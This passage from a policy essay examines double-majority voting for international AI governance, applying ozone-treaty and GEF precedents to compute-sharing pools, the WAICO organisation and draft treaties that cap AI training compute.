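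Dennis and colleagues also give three reasons for sharing, which are to speed up growth in poorer countries, to let those countries develop and regulate technology for themselves, and to serve the interests of leading AI states, which might want allies, customers or wider support for safety rules. A recipient that wants independence and a provider that wants a loyal customer could therefore support the same scheme but disagree about its terms.

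*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution, technology transfer and training with limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. A body built on that plan would have to decide what to withhold as well as what to share. Dennis and colleagues want poorer countries represented in decisions about AI and suggest consulting the intended users of a computing pool on the criteria for access. These principles don't settle how to count votes. The case for a double majority below draws on the record of the environmental funds, not on a published proposal to use the rule for AI.

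### A UN fund and an organisation in Shanghai

In 2024 the UN's AI Advisory Body recommended a global fund for AI. That September, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they asked the Secretary-General to develop voluntary ways of paying for AI capacity in developing countries. Neither step created a fund. If contributions are voluntary, each government will decide how much to give, as in the GEF, and a voting rule could cover only how to spend the money. In the Compact, members also planned a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Dennis and colleagues suggest as a possible place to discuss benefit sharing.

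China has moved faster with its own proposal, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. By November it had 38 founding members, and China was the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

WAICO's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make AI systems work together and support open-source software, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Members may want more than that. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that an Iranian official at the first summit called for all countries to have affordable access to computing power and models. The day after the signing, President Xi Jinping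 announced that China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026).

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the official account by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, refers to "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits" but does not mention voting. Any voting rules would be in the agreement, which Russia's foreign ministry has published, according to Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*.

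Waico's membership would make a double majority lopsided. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia, along with ten African and 12 Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026). The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that no G7 or EU country was among the first 29. China would therefore be one of the few AI developers in Waico, and if it were the only provider, a separate majority of providers would give it a veto. China's ambassador in Washington has invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. If the two countries were the only providers, either could block a decision alone.

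### Dividing 100 million chip-hours

Suppose several states pool 100 million chip-hours a year, where a chip-hour is one advanced AI chip running for one hour. That is the output of about 11,400 chips running continuously. Forty countries apply for a total of 250 million hours. A committee of seven providers and seven recipients divides the time under the Multilateral Fund's rule. If every member votes, a plan needs ten votes, including at least four from each group.

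| Plan | Providers in favour | Recipients in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank all applications by expected results; winners must use the providers' cloud companies for all their AI work | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 | Fails: ten votes, but no majority of recipients |
| Give each country 2.5 million hours, with no checks on users | 3 of 7 | 7 of 7 | Fails: ten votes, but no majority of providers |
| Give each country 1 million hours, rank applications for the other 60 million, check users, and leave the choice of cloud company for other work open | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 | Passes with 11 votes |

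All three plans would have passed under a plain two-thirds rule. The group condition stops providers from tying recipients to the providers' own companies, and stops recipients from giving computing time to users nobody has checked.

Dennis and colleagues point out that computing power does little for a country that lacks the engineers to use it. Equal shares could leave many chip-hours unused, while a ranking could send most of them to countries that already have strong universities. The third plan's guaranteed million chip-hours, enough to run about 114 chips all year, gives a small country something to build on without reserving too much of the pool.

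But the rule would not protect small applicants from large ones. If India, Brazil, Indonesia and Mexico held four of the recipients' seats, they could join six providers to pass a plan that ranked every application and guaranteed no country a minimum share, even if the other three recipients voted against it. Writing a minimum share into the founding agreement would protect small countries better than a group veto they do not control.

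If the GEF's formula counted hours instead of money, a provider that gave 45 million of the first 100 million hours could block any decision alone.

However, voting weight would shrink much faster than in the GEF. If the pool grew 3.3-fold a year, in line with recent estimates of world capacity, a provider that supplied half the computing power in the first year and then stopped would account for about 3 percent of the total after three years. This would reward providers for continuing to contribute, but early supporters would get little lasting credit.

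### Deadlock, suspension and other exceptions

Deadlock would do more harm here than in the Multilateral Fund, which can carry unspent money into its next budget, because unused chip time can't be saved for later. If providers took the chips back during a dispute and used them for their own work, they would lose little, while recipients would lose more than 8 million hours of chip time a month.

The pool would therefore need a default, such as repeating last year's division until the committee agreed on a new one. This would favour whoever liked last year's division and leave out new applicants, though setting aside a tenth of the hours for new applicants would reduce the second problem.

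Individual applications would also need a different procedure, because otherwise 14 governments might have to bargain over hundreds of research proposals. The committee could set the criteria by double majority and leave experts to rank the projects. A few members could ask for a review, as four members of the GEF Council can.

If someone used the pool to prepare a cyberattack, for example, the manager should be able to suspend them immediately, without first getting ten votes. The suspension could end after 30 days unless the committee confirmed it by double majority. This would let a provider stop an urgent threat without letting it use the same power to punish a country over an unrelated trade dispute.

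Finally, governments would keep control of their own contributions and export licences, so a plan could win a double majority and still fail because one government refused to let a particular country use its chips.

### Would equal control make conditions easier to accept?

Dennis and colleagues warn that providers might forbid recipients to develop competing models or require them to use only the provider's cloud services. Recipients with a veto could reject such terms and still agree to checks on who uses the chips. Providers could also benefit, because a recipient government would find it harder to dismiss a security check as a pretext for foreign control if most recipients on the committee had voted for it.

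Annual decisions would also help. A group that accepted stricter checks one year could ask for a larger guaranteed share the next, and both groups would know they had to work together again. A decision to release a model for anyone to download can't be revisited the next year, because nobody can reliably take back the copies.

But equal votes would not stop providers from threatening to leave. GEF recipients conceded on the Resource Allocation Framework after its supporters made a similar threat. A computing pool would be at least as vulnerable, since providers could redirect the chips to paying customers.

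### Chips and models that belong to companies

Donors under the ozone treaty could pay from their national budgets, but most of the world's AI computing power belongs to companies. Companies would not be parties to an agreement between states, so they would not vote or be directly bound by the result.

Governments could get around this by buying computing time. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the pool would cost $200 million a year, compared with the average of $120 million a year in new contributions to the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029. A group of rich states could afford this, and once they had paid in the money, the committee could control it much as the Executive Committee controls money for refrigerator factories.

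The pool could also use public machines. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have all invested in computing facilities for their own researchers, and could reserve some time on them for the pool. Relying on company donations would be riskier. Dennis and colleagues expect shareholders to resist giving away profits, and the same objection would apply to computing time.

Ownership also determines how easily a provider can withdraw what it has shared:

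| What providers share | Can they take it back? | What a double majority could usefully decide |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Not normally, once they have paid it in | Which projects to fund |
| Training | No, once people have learned the skills | Subjects, places and grants |
| Chips shipped to recipients | With difficulty, although suppliers can stop repairs and updates | Which countries receive them |
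| Cloud computing time | Yes, almost immediately | How to divide it, if contracts bind the supplier |
| Use of a company's model over the internet | Yes, almost immediately | Which users to subsidise |
| Models anyone can download | No, once people have copies | Support for using and adapting them |

Recipients have reason to worry about the fourth and fifth rows. In January 2025 OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela or Iran. The first four later became founding members of WAICO, and Iran joined in August 2026. Dennis and colleagues write that withdrawing promised benefits could leave a country worse off than if it had never relied on them. For instance, a hospital system built around a foreign model might have no replacement ready.

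Recipients could reduce the danger of a foreign company switching off their service by insisting on prepaid, multi-year contracts with more than one supplier. They could also ask for part of the contribution as chips located on their own territory. These protections would help them more than extra votes, since a vote cannot restart the service.

### What could consuming states withhold?

An AI-consuming state that stays out of a sharing scheme mainly gives up its own share. It does little damage to anyone else, whereas China and India could have harmed other countries by staying out of the ozone agreement. To bargain for equal votes, consuming states would need something else that providers want and cannot easily get elsewhere.

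Access to their markets could give some developing countries bargaining power. Dennis and colleagues note that growing populations and rising incomes are making many of these countries more important to AI companies. Losing a large market can also strengthen a company's rivals. According to InfoCom, Nvidia reported that its exclusion from the Chinese data-centre market had helped competitors build larger communities of customers and developers. India could threaten to switch from American suppliers to Chinese ones, or from Chinese to American, but a low-income country where few people can afford an AI subscription could not make the same threat.

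Competition between the United States and China has so far brought modest offers. The US Export-Import Bank authorised nearly $8 million of financing for foreign purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023. A separate American partnership pledged $100 million for training and wider access. China has offered 5,000 training places, which are useful but would not give any recipient a computing industry. Joining a single scheme with both powers might even weaken recipients' bargaining position, because the providers could agree on terms among themselves instead of outbidding each other.

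Data gives most countries less leverage. Developers have already copied much of the public web, and governments cannot recall it. Governments could still restrict new material, such as medical records or recordings in languages that current models handle badly. A company that wants to sell services in those languages would have a reason to pay for the recordings. But volunteers can also supply such data, as they did for the company Cohere's Aya project, which collected material from dozens of underrepresented languages. Developers are also using more artificial data, which may reduce their need for human sources.

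The Gulf states and parts of Southeast Asia have more to bargain with because they have energy and sites for data centres. Before granting permission to build, a host could demand that a data centre reserve some of its capacity for local users or the common pool. After it is built, the host can still tax it or cut its power. But other countries want the investment too, so a host that asks for too much may lose the next project to a neighbour.

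Minerals are hard to use in this way because mining is only the first step. China refines most of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips, and began restricting exports in 2023, but China is itself a leading AI developer. Qatar is a better example among the consumers because it produces a large share of the world's helium, which chipmakers need. However, Qatar can afford to buy computing power and has little need for a shared pool.

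Consuming states therefore have leverage, but it is divided unevenly among them. India has a market, Malaysia has data centres and Qatar has gas, while many of the countries that most need free computing time have little of any of these. Consuming states could gain more by negotiating as a bloc, as developing countries did over the GEF, but the stronger members would have to risk their own deals to help the weaker ones. A Gulf state that can buy chips directly from American companies has an obvious reason to refuse.

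A benefit-sharing scheme would most closely resemble the ozone bargain if it linked sharing to safety. Dennis and colleagues suggest making access to AI's benefits conditional on joining international efforts to reduce its risks. A country that could host dangerous AI work could then offer not to, and its refusal would affect everyone else. This would give Malaysia or the UAE much more leverage than Kenya, at least while Kenya has few large data centres.

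Such a bargain could also adapt the London Amendment's temporary protection for developing countries that report receiving too little help. A recipient that had not received the promised computing time could suspend some of its reporting duties or payments until the providers delivered it. Suspending its safety duties would put more pressure on providers, but could also endanger countries that had kept their promises.

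## Would the rule suit decisions that restrict dangerous AI work?

A double majority makes decisions harder to pass, so its effect on safety depends on what happens when no decision passes. Deadlock lets training go ahead if companies may train any model that governments have not jointly forbidden, but stops it if companies need joint approval first. None of the published treaty drafts discussed below uses a double majority, so this section uses invented votes to show what one would change.

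### One training run under two defaults

In the invented agreement among ten developer states and 180 consumer states, a decision needs at least 127 votes, including at least six from developers and 91 from consumers. In this example, a company in one of the developer states plans a training run much larger than any before it. Every state votes, and each either supports or opposes the run.

| States that support the run | If runs are allowed unless forbidden | If runs are forbidden unless approved |
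|---|---|---|
| 7 developers, 20 consumers | Goes ahead: 163 votes to forbid it, but only 3 from developers | Stopped: 27 votes to approve it |
| 10 developers, 100 consumers | Goes ahead: 80 votes to forbid it | Stopped: 110 votes to approve it |
| 3 developers, 170 consumers | Goes ahead: 17 votes to forbid it | Stopped: 173 votes to approve it, but only 3 from developers |
| 9 developers, 130 consumers | Goes ahead: 51 votes to forbid it | Goes ahead: 139 votes to approve it, with a majority in each group |
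| 2 developers, 30 consumers | Stopped: 158 votes to forbid it, with a majority in each group | Stopped: 32 votes to approve it |

In the most likely dispute, most developers want the run and most consumers fear it. Deadlock then benefits developers if runs are allowed by default, and consumers if runs need approval. If approval is needed, 64 consumers are enough to keep the run on hold.

Requiring approval also lets developers block each other's training runs. If 170 consumers but only three developers support a company's training run, perhaps because it would produce a model for medical research, the company's foreign rivals can stop it.

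States could therefore agree on the voting formula and still disagree widely about its effect. The Seabed Authority's members settled this question in favour of mining whenever its experts recommend a plan.

### A limit that loosens when nobody acts

An agreement can use different defaults for different kinds of work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with three defaults. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft treaty's limits depend on how many arithmetic operations a company uses to train a model.

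The draft lets anyone train freely below 10^22 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, inspectors from the United States and China must both approve the run in writing. Training above 10^24 is banned, although a technical body could make exceptions for work such as medical technology. The ban would cover models as large as some that companies had released by 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

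If governments cannot agree to change the ban, its computation limit becomes less strict over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations could after two years produce a model that would have taken 9 × 10^24 at the start, more than twice what DeepSeek-R1 used. Deadlock would then favour developers, even though the treaty forbids large runs by default.

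The same trend would weaken the monitoring of chips. The draft requires inspectors to watch any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. To catch equally capable models two years later, they would have to watch clusters with the computing power of about two H100s. The draft restricts research into better training methods partly to prevent this.

Negotiators could instead make the limit fall by a factor of three every year unless a double majority voted to stop it. Deadlock would then keep the limit roughly as strict as it was at the start. If progress in training methods slowed, the limit would become tighter than intended, and developers would need the consumers' votes to correct it.

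### How this differs from tightening the ozone schedules

The ozone treaty's adjustment procedure is the nearest precedent, because majorities of both groups can tighten existing limits and bind the states that voted no. An AI treaty could copy it for a training limit that all members had already ratified. The procedure would work less well for new kinds of AI. The ozone Parties need an amendment to add a chemical, and AI treaty members might also need one if researchers found a way to build dangerous systems with little computing power.

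The ozone procedure is also slow. An adjustment normally takes at least a year from proposal to effect, and the GEF can take months just to reach a vote. A training limit could become much less restrictive in that time, so Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. If a double majority had to approve it instead, five of ten developers could make it lapse. Keeping the change in force until both groups voted to lift it would prevent that, but one official's false alarm could then halt work for months.

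AI's military value gives developers another reason to resist limits, since each may fear that a rival will cheat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models two rival powers that can either keep an agreement or race. In one case, each values winning about 1.5 times as highly as the existing balance of power, and whoever breaks the agreement first has a 75 percent chance of winning. The paper finds that a perceived 10 percent risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both in the agreement.

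In a simplified version of the sum, where the existing balance is worth 1 and defeat is worth nothing, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.75, or about 1.13. If the risk of catastrophe is just over 11 percent, that value falls below 1 and keeping the agreement becomes the better choice. With a risk of 1 percent, racing is still worth about 1.11.

A government's vote could therefore depend on which experts it believes. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperforms humans at every task, and the rest did not. Nobody yet knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, whereas the ozone Parties at least knew which chemicals to restrict when they tightened their schedules in 1990.

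Both ozone groups also used the chemicals they were voting to restrict. Most consumers in an AI agreement would have no large training runs to give up, so a strict limit would affect them less directly, though they might lose useful products. But they could suffer as much as anyone from an accident or attack involving a model built elsewhere. Developers could argue that consumers would vote for limits too readily, and consumers could answer that developers were taking risks with other people's lives.

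### Voting rules in the treaty drafts

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It is meant as an illustration, and its writers acknowledge that they are not well versed in international law. Article III sets up a 15-member Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and the treaty's members elect the other ten with a fair spread across regions.

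Each Council member has one vote and none has a veto. Appointing or dismissing the treaty agency's head takes two-thirds of the votes, while most other decisions, including surprise inspections, take a simple majority. If members cannot reach consensus on a technical limit within 24 hours, they vote. Eight members could therefore lower the training limit over the objections of the United States and China. Six could do so at a meeting with the minimum attendance of ten.

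A double majority would take that power away. By the AI Index's count of notable models in 2025, four of the five permanent members would be developers, and Russia would be a consumer. If South Korea won an elected seat, the Council would have five developers and ten consumers. Under the Montreal formula, a decision would need at least ten votes, including those of at least three developers and six consumers, so any three developers could block a change to the limit.

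Those three could also block an inspection of each other's data centres. This would be a serious weakness, because members would have no reason to obey a limit if they could not check that others did. Inspections would need to go ahead unless majorities of both groups voted to stop them. The draft's *Article II* already sets a strict default for training by presuming that unauthorised work above the limits aims at superintelligence, so a company could not use a deadlocked Council as an excuse to start.

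Single states still have vetoes elsewhere in the system. Under *Article XIV*, the Council can change technical definitions by majority, but one member's objection defeats any amendment to the treaty, including changes to voting procedures. Negotiators who wanted a double majority would therefore have to include it from the start. According to the notes on *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, the Council may refer its recommendations on sanctions to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

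The draft by Scher and colleagues has a similar structure but gives control to two countries. The United States and China are the only initial members of its Executive Council, and both must agree to any change. They can invite other governments to join the discussion. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement would work without both countries, and that an agreement can adapt faster if few governments have to approve changes.

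The two could also raise the training limit tenfold without asking anyone else. Requiring a majority of the other members as well would prevent this. Requiring that majority to lower the limit would make less sense, since it would give opponents of a stricter limit another way to block it.

Two other proposals leave the voting rule open. One, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would also ban training above 10^24 operations. Members would review that limit at least once a year, but the treaty includes no procedure for changing it if they disagree. A future agency would adjust the limit, and could lift it given compelling evidence that the agency could build human-level AI safely. The treaty would take effect once two states had ratified it, but a double majority could not work properly until each group had several members.

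Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a framework convention whose council would set risk thresholds and decide on enforcement, but they do not specify how the council would vote. They sort AI systems into four levels of risk. Systems at the lowest level would need no common rules, those at the second would need a licence, and those at the third could be developed only in a joint international laboratory. Nobody could build systems at the highest level until adequate safeguards existed.

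A double majority in that council would make it hard to move a system from one level to another, so it would matter a great deal who classified it first. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want a scientific commission to assess the risks and regulators to rely on the most cautious reasonable estimates. If the commission's rating stood until both groups voted to change it, the scientists would in effect decide whenever the council deadlocked.

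The closest thing to a group veto is in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which considers AI chips with a built-in processor that enforces internationally agreed rules. A new rule would need the signature of every member of a small set of "approvers", mostly major states or blocs. Smaller states could share an approver's place and vote as a bloc, which would give them a reason to join. Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, but a majority of approvers could renew it, so no single state could make the existing rules lapse by refusing to sign.

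| Arrangement | Could others lower the limit if the United States and China object? | Could the United States and China raise it by themselves? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft on the book's website | Yes, with 8 of the Council's 15 votes | No, they would need six more votes |
| Scher and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Chip rules, with both countries and a bloc of smaller states as approvers | No | No |
| Double majority with 10 developers and 180 consumers | Yes, with at least six other developers | No |

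### The case for a double majority

The rule would give consuming states a say over a danger they cannot avoid by staying out of the agreement. Because decisions would need a separate majority of these states, they could stop the leading powers from relaxing a limit to suit their own companies. Cass-Beggs and colleagues object that a few people in rich countries now make decisions that could put the whole world at risk, and they want a globally representative process.

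They may also need protection from how other states enforce the limit. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), its draft lets members use sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks against facilities developing superintelligence. The Executive Council would then review whether an attack was necessary and proportionate. Since the Council acts by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. A country that hosted foreign data centres could be attacked without having had a vote on the rules.

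Developer countries need protection too, because the treaty would achieve little without them. None is likely to join if consumer countries could ban all large training runs by themselves. Under a double majority, a limit passes only if it is supported by most of the governments that would have to enforce it on their own companies.

It also prevents one reckless government from setting the level of risk for everyone. The paper on chip rules points out that if every approver must agree to a new restriction, the one most willing to take risks effectively decides. Suppose the ten developers would accept different chances of catastrophe from a training run. The most cautious accepts up to 1 percent, the next up to 2 percent, and so on up to 10 percent. If enough consumers support whichever motion comes to a vote, the results are as follows:

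| Developers who must agree | Riskiest run that can go ahead if runs are allowed unless forbidden | Riskiest run that can go ahead if runs are forbidden unless approved |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 10% | 1% |
| Six of ten | 6% | 5% |

Requiring developers to agree unanimously would let the boldest developer block a restriction if the work is allowed by default, and let the most cautious developer block an approval if the work is banned by default. With a majority rule, developers near the middle would decide how the group votes in both cases. The default would still determine the outcome whenever most developers voted one way and most consumers voted the other.

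### The case against it

Double-majority voting would let the states whose companies create the danger veto limits on themselves. If training runs were allowed by default, five developer states could block a limit that the other 185 states supported. Requiring approval before each run would solve this, but developer states would have to accept that default when they joined, and those planning the largest runs would have the most reason to refuse.

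The group veto might also be too weak to attract the states an agreement most needs. In the example with ten developers, six other developers could join the consumers to forbid an American training run that Washington considered vital to its defence. China would face the same risk. Forethought cites a study of about 300 organisations, which found that those dealing with security were more likely to require unanimity. Forethought's note is rough and relies partly on language models, but the pattern is what one would expect if governments dislike being outvoted on matters of survival.

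Bringing in more governments has a drawback even when they all want a limit. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* describes a similar trade-off for a joint project to build human-level AI. The design it favours would be less vulnerable to stalemate in the Security Council than a project led by the United Nations, but also less legitimate and less likely to include China.

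The United States and China have so far accepted much less than a binding vote. They have agreed to a dialogue on AI, and the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. MIRI's plan also starts with modest steps, such as a joint promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and secure channels between officials. Binding limits on training come only after the two countries have tested ways of checking each other's compliance.

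The United States and China might accept a rule that gives each of them a veto and the other members a collective veto. Raising the training limit would then need the consent of both countries and a majority of the other members. This would protect consumers against a private deal between the two powers, but either power could also block a stricter limit. An automatic yearly reduction would avoid that problem, because the limit would keep falling unless the United States, China and most other members agreed to stop it. The two governments would have to accept the reduction when they signed, and under MIRI's draft either could still leave with 12 months' notice.
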